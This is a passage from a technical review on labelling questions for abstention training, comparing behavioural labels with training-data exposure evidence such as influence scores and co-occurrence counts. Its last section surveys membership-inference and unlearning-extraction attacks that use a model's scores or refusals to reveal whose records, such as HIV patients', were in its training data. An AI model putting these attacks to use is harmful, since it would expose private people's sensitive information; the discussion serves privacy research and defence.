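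These percentages may overstate how well the methods would work on a whole training set. To save computation, the researchers scored all the removed sentences for each fact but only 5 million of the other 193 million Wikipedia sentences. With the full set, each supporting sentence would have been ranked against many more unrelated ones.

### The top 500 documents in larger models

Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to two of Cohere's Command R models, which have 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and ranked 5 million documents sampled from its pretraining data by their influence on its response to each question. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's.

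The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, so a random sample was less likely to include a document with the answer. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that larger models depend less on documents that state the fact. Some of the documents found were in other languages, including a Portuguese news story about a climber on Everest for a question about the world's tallest mountain.

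Although the two models had trained on the same data, the average correlation between their influence scores was only 0.02 across 36 questions that both received. Either the models learned the same things from different text or the scores are mostly noise. In both cases, a developer could not reuse one model's scores to label questions for another.

### Could a score show that a fact is missing?

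Ranking documents by influence cannot show that a fact is missing from the training data, because some document always comes first. If a model has never seen a person's birthday, the top-ranked document may only mention someone with the same surname. An influence score could support the label "abstain" only if it were comparable across questions and reliably lower for facts the model cannot recall than for those it can.

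*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a similar method for detecting anomalous behaviour, which measures how strongly a set of trusted examples can account for a model's own output. A version for facts would check whether any training document can account for the model's answer.

#### Total influence

One candidate is the sum of all the positive influence scores for a question. But this sum can be low because the model knows the answer well. If the query's target in the two-weight example were 2 instead of 3, the model would be exactly right, so the query's gradient and every document's influence would be zero. Similarly, when a language model gives the right answer a probability close to 1, the gradient for that answer is close to zero.

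Chang and colleagues' results show the same tendency. In the test on Wikipedia sentences, one training step on a passage retrieved by TrackStar raised the right answer's probability by an average of 0.69 percentage points if the model already answered correctly, and by 1.42 points if it did not, because those answers had more room to improve. A developer could use the size of the increase to identify facts the model does not know, but the probability of the right answer gives the same information more directly.

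Ruis and colleagues partly corrected for this by dividing each score by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to its whole response. They also included control questions about invented things. In one, they told the model that the tallest mountain on the planet Zog is called Wirtu, then asked for the mountain's name. No training document could have contained this fact, yet total influence was usually higher for these controls than for arithmetic and algebra questions, as it was for questions about real facts. The correction may have contributed to this, because a response copied from the prompt has a high probability, and dividing by a small −ln *p* inflates the score. Whatever the cause, high total influence does not show that the model learned the fact in training.

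#### Concentration of influence

Another possibility is that a few documents dominate when the model knows a fact, while influence is spread more evenly when it is guessing. Ruis and colleagues' data allow a small test of this. Among the top 500 documents, influence fell with rank roughly as a power law, and a steeper slope means that the leading documents dominate more. These are the average slopes for factual questions, with standard deviations:

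| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 7 billion weights | −0.34 ± 0.03 | −0.34 ± 0.04 |
| Model with 35 billion weights | −0.32 ± 0.05 | −0.34 ± 0.04 |

A slope of −0.34 means that the hundredth document has about a fifth as much influence as the first, whether the answer is right or wrong. About 20 questions per group is too few to rule out a slight difference between right and wrong answers, but a useful predictor would need a much larger difference.

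#### What the influential documents say

The content of the top documents may be more informative than their scores. Sindlinger and colleagues compared facts the model had learned with facts it had not, under several definitions of learning. With few exceptions, a larger share of the top ten sentences named both entities when the model had learned the fact. This suggests a link between influence and learning, but an average difference does not show how accurately the method would label individual facts, and they did not report an AUC. Their ranking also required the right answer and a list of the sentences that name both entities, which would already give a developer the co-occurrence count.

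Chang and colleagues found no such advantage for known facts. On the Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar placed a supporting sentence in the top ten for 48.9% of the facts the model answered correctly and 51.5% of those it did not.

A developer could instead trace the answer the model gives and check whether any influential document states it. When Chang and colleagues did this for wrong answers, at least one of the top ten C4 passages stated the model's answer in 28.5% of cases. When they traced the correct answer to every question, whether or not the model had given it, the rate was 51.5%. If that rate also holds for the questions the model answered correctly, then labelling a question "abstain" when no top-ten passage states the model's answer would catch 71.5% of wrong answers and wrongly flag 48.5% of right ones, for an AUC of about 0.6.

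The real figure might be somewhat higher, because many of the "wrong" answers with supporting passages were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset's answer was "comedian". But this rule depends on finding text that states the answer, and keyword search finds such text better than TrackStar does.

### What influence scores cost

Ranking all of the pretraining data for a single question with Ruis and colleagues' method would take about as much computation as pretraining itself. They reduced the computation by sampling 5 million documents and processing about 100 questions together, which was close to the most they could hold in memory. Their approximation of the curvature still required about 70 billion numbers for the smaller model and 320 billion for the larger one.

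TrackStar calculates a compressed gradient for each passage once and stores it, which avoids repeating most of this work for new questions. The stored gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage, roughly 60 times the size of infini-gram's C4 index, which supports exact phrase counts. Storing gradients at the same rate for the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 32B would take about 2.5 petabytes.

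Even small experiments take a lot of computing time. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that reproducing theirs would take about 730 hours on one graphics processor, although their largest model had only 356 million weights.

Bao and colleagues save computation by first selecting documents similar in meaning to the query and calculating influence only for those. This makes sense for explaining an answer, but the initial search alone provides much of the evidence for an exposure label, since it shows whether the training data contain anything about the fact.

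Behavioural labels require far less computation than calculating a gradient for every passage in C4. If a developer asks a model 10,000 questions eight times each, at 100 tokens per attempt, the model processes 8 million tokens. Calculating the gradients means processing 160 billion tokens, 20,000 times as many, and each token takes more computation because the calculation runs backwards through the model as well as forwards.

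## Using exposure evidence as labels for abstention training

Behavioural labels contain errors, so exposure labels can be useful without being perfect. They would help if they took less work to produce than behavioural labels, or if they were wrong on different questions.

### How developers make behavioural labels

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) set out the basic method. They had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. They then fine-tuned the model on the reference answers, adding "I am sure" where it had answered correctly and "I am unsure" where it had not. Later versions usually replace the reference answer with "I don't know" where the model was wrong.

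The evaluation used average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On factual questions from subject areas left out of the training set, the method raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning to 77.3, but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 78.1 to 74.6.

A variant of R-Tuning needs no reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the entropy of its answers measures how much they vary:

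*u* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the ten attempts that gave each answer. Ten identical answers give 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the label "unsure". This variant generally scored higher than the original, but it labels a question "sure" if the model gives the same wrong birthday ten times. It also labels half of the questions "unsure" regardless of how many the model can answer correctly.

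Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts more finely. They asked each question repeatedly with different example questions in the prompt, and used both the model's most probable answer and randomly sampled ones:

| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not needed |
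| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not needed |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right |

During fine-tuning, the model learned to answer Unknown questions more slowly than the others, and it hallucinated more as it learned them. This is the main experimental reason for not labelling unknown facts "answer", although Kaplan and colleagues later attributed much of the added hallucination to forgetting.

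The categories also predicted later performance well. After fine-tuning, accuracy on HighlyKnown facts stayed above 95%. Gekhman and colleagues compared their Unknown category with a test that needs less computation, which asks the model how likely a given answer is to be true. When both methods marked the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model could answer many more of the questions marked by this test than of those in the Unknown category.

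#### Dropping the doubtful cases

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An and colleagues tried to remove label errors by discarding questions near the boundary between known and unknown. They tested the model on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's hidden state at the end of a question, whether the model would answer correctly. They applied the classifier to the remaining training questions and kept the 25% farthest from its decision boundary. They labeled each of these questions by the side of the boundary it fell on, so a lucky guess on that question could not directly affect its label.

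Their overall score combines two abilities: correctly answering the questions the original model could answer, and declining the ones it could not. A model does well only if it does both. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B, which the researchers fine-tuned only on TriviaQA:

| Source of the labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question (R-Tuning) | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
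| Classifier, without the distance filter | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Classifier, clearest 25% only | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |

Filtering helped on all four question sets. But on SimpleQA, the best of these models scored 94.8 for declining unknown questions and only 18.4 for answering known ones. It had learned to decline hard questions without learning which of them it could answer.

Discarding the middle cases may also have a downside. Gekhman and colleagues found that MaybeKnown examples were important in fine-tuning, although they trained models to answer, not to abstain.

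#### A recent pipeline

The report on *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a pipeline for making abstention data. A language model writes six questions about each passage collected from public sources. After checks on wording and accuracy, a language model reviews each question and either keeps the answer or replaces it with the label [IDK]. It chooses [IDK] when the answer depends on a particular source or date, such as the calories in a product or a current statistic.

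These [IDK] labels are neither behavioural nor exposure labels, because they describe the question rather than the model's knowledge. In the next step, which is behavioural, the pipeline generates four responses to each question and keeps only those that are fully correct or abstain. One question can therefore supply examples of both answering and abstaining. The team generated most of its fine-tuning data with two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. If these also generated the abstention examples, the examples reflect those models' knowledge, which may differ from K2-Horizon's.

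The team also used reinforcement learning on 15,000 prompts, about half of which tested factual recall and abstention. On the AA-Omniscience test, this lowered the largest model's hallucination rate from 84.9% to 79.2%, while its accuracy rose only from 23.5% to 23.8%. The hallucination rate fell further, to 65.1%, when the team merged this version with four others trained for different skills, so the abstention data cannot account for the whole improvement.

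### Errors in behavioural labels

If a model gets a birthday right in 30% of attempts, a label based on one attempt will be "answer" 30% of the time. If the label instead requires more than half of eight attempts to be right, that chance falls to about 6%. Repeated attempts don't filter out a guess that is consistently right. Such a guess may still be useful to the person asking, so labelling it "answer" is an error only if the developer wants the model to state only what it has stored, rather than to guess well.

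The label also depends on the answer format and on the direction of the question. Several prompts reduce this problem and multiply the cost.

That cost is modest for most purposes. Calderon and colleagues put the full test of a frontier model on WikiProfile at about $500, or about 23 cents per fact. The test covers 2,150 facts and 160 answers per fact, with and without thinking. If every answer cost the same, eight answers to one plain question would cost about a twentieth as much per fact, or roughly $1,200 for 100,000 facts.

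Behavioural labels also go out of date when the model changes. In the Wikipedia-trained models of Gottesman and colleagues, the share of facts newly learned was highest in the last 20,000 steps of training, so labels from a slightly earlier version would have missed many of them. Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning can then erase facts, which would leave many earlier "answer" labels false. It is safest to repeat the test after each major stage of training.

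### Replacing them with exposure labels

Exposure labels avoid some of these errors and introduce others:

| | Behavioural label | Exposure label |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The model's answers | Counts or other evidence about its training data |
| Access needed | The model | Usually the training data |
| Typical false "answer" | A lucky guess | A frequent fact that the model cannot recall |
| Typical false "abstain" | A correct answer in the wrong format | A rare fact that the model can recall |
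| Models of different sizes trained on the same data | Can get different labels | Get the same labels |
| Effect of forgetting | Appears when the developer repeats the test | Does not appear |

Counting exposure once for several models saves work, but models of different sizes often need different labels. Four of the K2-Horizon models, with about 4 to 36 billion weights, were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Labels based on exposure counts would be the same for all four, even though the larger models can presumably recall more.

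The Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested show how many labels can be wrong for a strong model. Suppose a developer treats facts from the least visited fifth of pages as rare and labels them all "abstain". Gemini 3 Pro directly recalls about 60% of these facts (0.945 × 0.633), so that share of the labels would teach it to decline questions it can answer. With thinking, the share of wrong labels rises to about 79% (0.945 × 0.834).

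Applying the same calculation to the most visited fifth gives these figures for every 1,000 facts of each kind:

| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known without thinking | 598 | 842 |
| Known with thinking | 788 | 954 |

If the developer labelled the popular facts "answer", 158 of those labels would be wrong when the model answers without thinking and 46 when it answers with thinking. Most of the harm therefore comes from the "abstain" labels. The figures understate needless refusals, because a fact counts as known only if the model passes all four plain questions about it. However, the model passes a question if only a majority of its answers are correct, so a developer who requires near certainty would count fewer facts as known.

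The same rule would work well for Gemma 3 1B, which knows fewer than 1% of the WikiProfile facts without thinking. A developer could lower the cut-off for Gemini until few known facts fell below it. But finding that cut-off requires testing the model, so the labels would be partly behavioural.

Actual counts from Gemini's training data, which Google has not published, might separate known from unknown facts better than page views do. But they would have to be much better for "abstain" to be a safe label for rare facts.

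### Facts whose exposure is known in advance

Researchers can avoid counting exposures by using facts that a model cannot have seen. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

*SEAT* (2025), a method for teaching a model new facts without weakening its ability to abstain, uses several datasets of unseen material. One has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, another has 20 invented contracts, and a third covers real news from after the models' training cutoffs.

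Invented names still need checking, because a plausible name may belong to someone. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) searched the Pile for 1,000 names per relation, half real and half invented. Depending on the relation, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name appeared between zero and two times. Even a few matches show that some "invented" names already existed, though perhaps for someone or something else.

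Events after the training cutoff raise a different difficulty, because a model with no exposure to the new fact may still have an outdated answer that its training data supports well, such as the name of a former prime minister. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of questions that models should decline, has a category called "Stale" for such cases.

#### Setting exposure by paraphrase

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, went further and controlled how familiar each invented fact was. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses two LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and train while leaving the original weights unchanged:

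1. The researchers train a "knowledge" LoRA on statements about invented people, with several paraphrases of each statement.
2. They freeze it and train a "skill" LoRA on top of it to perform a task, such as writing biographies of those people.
3. They remove the knowledge LoRA and keep the skill LoRA, which now has to work with the facts in the original model.

Because the knowledge LoRA already holds the facts the task requires, training does not push the skill LoRA to invent them. The researchers can also train several knowledge LoRAs with different facts about the same person. One might contain only the birth year of the invented Avery Linwood, and another only the birthplace. The right biography then depends on which knowledge LoRA is attached, so the skill LoRA must learn to use the facts the model has stored.

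To teach abstention, the researchers reduce the number of paraphrases for some facts, sometimes to zero. If a fact has fewer paraphrases than a chosen threshold, they change the answer to every question that depends on it to "I don't know". These are exposure labels in the strict sense, because they are based on the number of training statements rather than the model's answers. The method works only with invented facts, because the original model might already have learned real ones.

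The researchers needed to make sure that their invented people did not exist, so they normally discarded anyone whose name matched a Wikipedia entry. In a footnote, they report similar performance when they instead filtered by how often the name occurred in a public pretraining collection. They used these counts to help choose which people to include, not to decide which questions to label "I don't know".

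#### Controlling the whole training set

A developer can also choose all of the training data. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a training set of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. About 20% of the questions generated from the articles call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer because they are absurd, ambiguous or unanswerable. The researchers added these questions because the model would otherwise see only questions with confident answers.

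They then asked their largest model about 500 subjects of the source articles and 600 subjects of other Wikipedia articles. It abstained on 20% of the first group and 67% of the second. Of the checkable claims in its answers, 82% were true for the first group and 62% for the second. OLMoE, a model with a similar number of active parameters trained on web text, abstained on only 7% of the second group, and 81% of its checkable claims were true.

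The SYNTH model evidently learned to treat unfamiliar subjects differently, although the refusal examples were based on the type of question, not on how often a subject appeared. It still attempted answers about a third of the subjects that had no source article. Exposure to these subjects was not exactly zero, and some of the attempts may have drawn on mentions in other articles. The comparison with OLMoE also cannot isolate the effect of the refusal examples, because the two models were trained on very different data and OLMoE had probably seen many of the 600 subjects.

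### Do clean examples teach the right skill?

Prereq-Tune provides the best evidence that a skill learned from invented facts can carry over to real ones. Even when all the training biographies described invented people, the model could write biographies of real people once the researchers removed the knowledge LoRA. With the full method, it made fewer factual errors than models trained with earlier methods, in both long texts and short answers. These results show that a model can learn to rely on what it has stored, but not that it will decline the right questions about real but obscure facts.

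*PhantomBench* compares how often existing models abstain on invented, rare and common concepts. A concept counted as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, an open collection of training data, and as common if it appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, type of concept and type of question, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts and 0.322 with those for common concepts.

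This similarity suggests that training on invented concepts would also change how a model treats rare ones. The model might learn to decline questions about anything that looks unfamiliar, including rare facts it knows, which is the error in the Gemini example. The benchmark measured how existing models behave and involved no training, so its results cannot be used to estimate how large this effect would be.

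*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) gives some idea of how much abstention examples reduce accuracy. The researchers inserted 150 facts into Llama 3.1 8B and varied the share of abstention examples in the training data from 10% to 50%. Abstention rose by nearly 53%, while accuracy on questions fell by 6.2%. The loss is small by comparison, but whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the additional abstentions replaced false answers.

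Behavioural labels also transfer imperfectly. An and colleagues' models declined too many questions on SimpleQA, and Terven and colleagues' answer selector did worse on a new question set than refusing every question would have. Poor transfer is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer behavioural labels. Their advantage is that developers can make them for real rare facts, which invented names can only approximate.

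### What abstention training changes inside the model

A model may already distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones before anyone trains it to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this distinction with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden states into many simpler patterns. They found that some patterns were active for entities the model could recall facts about, and others for entities it could not.

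When the researchers artificially strengthened these patterns, a chat model refused questions about people it had learned about, or invented details about people it hadn't. Because they had trained the autoencoders on the base model, before it was fine-tuned as an assistant, they conclude that fine-tuning reused an existing recognition mechanism to control refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model apparently could not recall any of his papers.

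This explains how a famous name can trigger a false answer, since the model may recognise the entity without knowing the fact in question. It also exposes a weakness of training on invented names, where the entity and the fact are both always unknown. The model can get every example right by declining whenever it does not recognise the name, and it will still answer when asked what Einstein had for breakfast on his thirtieth birthday. To teach the difference, a developer also needs examples that pair familiar names with unknown details. Conversely, putting "abstain" labels on rare facts that the model knows would teach it to refuse despite recognising the name.

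#### When the signal comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models answer even when their hidden states contain signs that a question is unanswerable. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The researchers compared the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring one that would begin an abstention:

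margin = best answering logit − best abstaining logit

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could look for the components that mattered to it. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate and, separately, pressure to close every gate. The components whose gates resisted this pressure made up between 2% and 12% of each model.

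The model components that promote answering tend to act in early layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Multiplying the output of the answering components by ten almost eliminated needless refusals, but multiplying the output of the abstaining components by as much as 1,000 hardly reduced the number of false answers.

A small classifier that used the components' activity was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin alone at deciding when to answer, and it made 2.5 times fewer needless refusals.

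The three question sets provide limited evidence about rare facts. One contained questions with no definite answer, and the other two came with texts that lacked the answer. A model might behave differently when it has forgotten a rare fact, such as a person's birthday. The researchers also studied finished models and did not compare them before and after abstention training, so the idea that such training strengthens the late signals remains a hypothesis.

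### From a count to a decision

Whatever the source of the evidence, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for errors. If a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores zero, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*). A developer who thinks a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good should therefore set the threshold at 0.75.

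The labels themselves can shift this threshold during training. In K2-Horizon's reinforcement learning, an answerable question earned 1 for a correct answer, 0.25 for abstaining and 0 for an error. For a question labelled [IDK], abstaining earned 1 and any answer earned 0. Let *q* be the chance that a question belongs to the answerable group, and *p* the chance of a correct answer if it does. Answering earns *qp* on average, and abstaining earns 0.25*q* + (1 − *q*). Answering is therefore better only when:

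*p* > 1/*q* − 0.75

If the question is certainly answerable (*q* = 1), the threshold is 0.25. If *q* is 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.5. If *q* is below about 0.57, abstaining is better however sure the model is of the answer. A developer who wrongly labels many rare facts [IDK] lowers *q* for every question that resembles them. The model then learns to decline such questions even when it would almost certainly be right.

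A count does less damage as one input to *p* than as a label. Terven and colleagues estimated *p* by asking Qwen3-14B whether a proposed answer was true, taking the difference *z* between the logits for "True" and "False", and fitting a curve to 500 questions with known results. A developer could add the co-occurrence count *n* to the same formula:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bz* + *c* ln(1 + *n*)

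The fitting procedure chooses *a*, *b* and *c* so that the predicted chances match the model's record of right and wrong answers. The logarithm makes the step from 10 documents to 100 matter about as much as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. For illustration, suppose *c* is 0.2. The estimated chance of a correct answer would then be:

| Evidence from the model (*a* + *bz*) | No documents | 10 documents | 10,000 documents |
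|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (−0.5) | 38% | 49% | 79% |
| Strong (2) | 88% | 92% | 98% |

With a threshold of 0.6, the count determines whether the model answers only when the evidence from the model is weak. The model would therefore still answer a question about a rare fact that it recalls confidently.

If *c* is close to zero, the count adds little information beyond the model's own confidence. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with wording counts suggest *c* will be small, since the gain on TriviaQA was under one percentage point. Counts of how often the subject appears with the correct answer might do better, but they are available only when preparing labels.

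The values of *c* may also not work for other questions, as Terven and colleagues' poor results on their second question set suggest. Finding *c* for a new set of questions again requires testing the model on some of them, which exposure labels were supposed to replace.

### A comparison still to be made

No published study appears to have trained a model to abstain using labels based on counts from real pretraining data and compared it with one trained on behavioural labels. Prereq-Tune uses exposure labels for invented facts. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses pretraining data statistics to decide when a model should search, but does not train it to abstain. The SYNTH researchers knew which articles their model had trained on, but did not use that knowledge to label questions.

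OLMo 2 32B would suit a first comparison because infini-gram already has an index of all its training stages. K2-Horizon would allow a test of how size matters, since four of its models share their pretraining data, though an index of 22 trillion tokens could take up to about 154 terabytes. A fair experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Collect questions about real facts, from very common to very rare, in both directions. Keep every entity in the test set out of the training set.
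2. Label the training questions from one answer, from repeated answers, from co-occurrence counts and from the combined formula. Add a control with randomly assigned labels.
3. Give each version the same number of "abstain" labels. Otherwise, one model might make fewer errors only because it had learned to refuse more often.
4. Choose the cut-off for the pure count labels without looking at the model's answers to the questions being labelled.
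5. Fine-tune copies of the same model with the same settings, several times for each kind of label.
6. Test each copy twice, once with permission to abstain and once with an instruction to answer every question. The second test shows which refusals withheld a correct answer.
7. Score the results at several thresholds and report the cost of the labels, including the index.

The evaluation should score rare facts that the model knows as a separate group, because an overall average could hide needless refusals on them. It should also include questions about invented people, events after the training cutoff, and unrecorded details of familiar people. A model that declines only questions with unfamiliar names would do well on the invented people but fail on the unrecorded details.

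On present evidence, behavioural labels from repeated answers would probably work better than exposure counts for a large model, because it can recall many rare facts. The gap might be narrower for a small model that fails to store most of them. Counts might also help clean behavioural labels. If a model gives a correct answer that a thorough search cannot find in its training data, the answer is more likely to be a lucky guess. Another version of the labels could therefore leave out every question on which the two kinds of evidence disagree, as An and colleagues left out those near their classifier's decision boundary.

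## What counts, membership scores and refusals reveal about people

Labelling questions by exposure requires a reliable test of what the training data contained. When the questions are about people, the same test reveals whose data the developer used, and a more accurate test reveals more.

Suppose a clinic that treats only people with HIV fine-tunes a language model on its patients' records. Anyone who finds out that a particular person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis without reading the record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which set out the problem, used a similar example. Its attack targeted classifiers, which sort records into categories, and was right more than 70% of the time on discharge records from Texas hospitals.

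Shokri and colleagues distinguish the harm of membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. A model that links a visible trait to a genetic risk reveals something about people who never supplied any data, and no useful model can avoid that. Membership inference concerns the extra risk that people take on when they let a developer train on their records.

### Indexes and membership scores

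A phrase index of the clinic's records would expose patients directly, since searching for a patient's full name would return at least one match and searching for most other names would return none. This would be true even if the index returned only counts. The clinic could hide all low counts, but a developer needs those to tell rare facts from missing ones.

A clinic is unlikely to publish such an index, and the existing public indexes reveal less because they mostly cover web pages that anyone could already read. But even public information can harm someone's privacy when taken out of context, as Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of what language models memorise. An index can bring together scattered mentions of a private person and keep a page searchable after its owner has taken it down.

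Membership scores need no index, but they rarely show whether a single document was in the pretraining data. The clinic cannot rely on that weakness, because fine-tuning uses much smaller datasets, often for several passes. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) cites studies that consistently found fine-tuned models far more vulnerable than pretrained ones. The attacker may not need the full record. *EL-MIA* (2025) defines a version of membership inference in which the attacker has a sentence with the name removed and tests whether a particular name was in the original.

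Even records that a developer considered and rejected may be at risk. In *CoLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that being in the pool of candidate records could reveal that someone took part in HIV screening. Their attack detected membership of the pool with an AUC above 0.80 for Pythia-160M, a small language model. But the version for attackers who don't know how records were selected scores each text by how it clusters with others, not by the model's output. It may therefore detect how the pool differs from other text, as the blind attacks on WikiMIA did.

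A developer can avoid most of this exposure by keeping the index, the scores and the labels in-house and withholding the model's word probabilities. If it releases the weights, outsiders can calculate membership scores themselves. The developer cannot withhold refusals, because users have to see them.

### Refusals

Suppose the clinic's model abstains on exactly what it has not seen, and an outsider gains access to it:

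1. The outsider asks when a neighbour's next appointment is.
2. If the neighbour is not a patient, the records contain no appointment and the model says "I don't know".
3. If the model gives a date, the neighbour must be a patient. The date itself does not have to be sensitive, or even correct.

A model that guesses gives patients some cover, because it also invents appointments for people who have none. Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 adults are patients, and the outsider asks about one adult at random. The following rates are invented for illustration:

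| Model | Answers about patients | Answers about others | Chance that a person it answers about is a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses freely | 98% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Abstains fairly well | 90% | 20% | 4.3% |
| Abstains very well | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| Never answers about others | 90% | 0% | 100% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after an answer = odds before × (answer rate for patients ÷ answer rate for others)

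Abstention training aims to lower the answer rate for people the model has no information about while keeping it high for the rest. Successful training therefore increases the ratio of the second rate to the first, which exposes patients. Behavioural labels have the same effect as exposure labels. If the model has not retained some patients' records, it will decline to answer about them, so a refusal no longer proves that someone is not a patient, but an answer still suggests that they are.

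A model's answer does not strictly prove that a fact was in its training data, because the model can infer or guess the fact. According to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), a model may even reproduce a text word for word without having trained on that exact text. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to have guessed or inferred a personal identifier or a long passage.

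No published study appears to have measured this leak in a language model trained to abstain on anything outside its training data, so the argument is an inference. Three related experiments support parts of it.

The closest is Zhu and Yang's test for people, which uses only the model's written replies. They report an AUC of 0.938 for Qwen2.5-72B, whose training data is secret, although the clues may again have revealed which people were invented. Abstention training would bring real models closer to Zhu and Yang's assumption that a model never produces facts about people it has not seen.

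The second experiment concerns systems that search a private collection before answering. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a particular document was in such a collection. They asked questions about the document, checked whether it supported the claims in the answers, and counted "I don't know" as evidence that it was absent. With five questions, they reached an AUC of up to 0.991. This is probably much easier than detecting a record from a model's weights, because a search system can read the document when it answers. But the result means that moving the clinic's records from the weights to a search system would not hide who the patients are from anyone allowed to ask.

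Refusals can also reveal that someone *was* in the data. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning, which is further training meant to stop a model from revealing selected information. They used the unusual refusals of models with 7 to 8 billion weights to identify the one removed person or entity in every test. They also reconstructed up to 95% of the questions the models had learned to refuse. They recovered 96% of the removed questions from one model that no longer revealed any of the removed answers.

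Some unlearning methods made the model refuse a wider range of questions than others. Broad refusals blocked questions the model should have answered, but narrowing them made it easier to identify exactly which questions had been removed. If the clinic taught its model to refuse questions only about its patients, someone could use the refusals to list those patients.

### How certain a disclosure has to be

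Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that the danger is mostly theoretical. They consider an attack a real threat only if its precision, the share of flagged records that are members, is at least 95%. Precision falls as members become rarer, and they assume that 10% of records are members, whereas most studies use test sets in which half are. The attack on the Texas hospital records detected 86% of members and wrongly flagged about 39% of non-members, so its precision is 69% when half of the records are members but only 20% when a tenth are.

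The review covers 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Of these, 16 met the standard for precision, but none of those also met all the other conditions, which were that the attack needed only a reasonable amount of computation and that the target model was competitive and not *overfitted*. An overfitted model performs much better on its training data than on new data. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that developers who add strong privacy protections because of these attacks may be losing accuracy for little benefit. They note that even a 1% loss can have serious consequences in medicine.

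They also describe a "membership paradox". To infer a hidden detail about someone with certainty, an attacker needs training data that cover the whole population, because otherwise the matching record might belong to somebody else. But if the data cover everyone, a person's membership in them is not secret.

This argument is weaker for the clinic. All of its patients share the diagnosis, so membership in the dataset reveals it, even though the records cover only a small part of the population. The review acknowledges that revealing membership in such a dataset can violate privacy. A full name and date of birth also usually identify a single person. The review covers classifiers, not language models. It also excludes overfitted models as unrealistic, but a model fine-tuned for several passes on a few thousand records may well be overfitted.

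The 95% standard is also debatable. In the town example, the model that abstains very well falls far short of this standard, but one of its answers raises the chance that a neighbour is a patient from 1% to 48%. An employer might act on a much lower chance. The review's standard is better suited to a court that must establish whether a record was in the data than to a person who could be harmed by a rumour.

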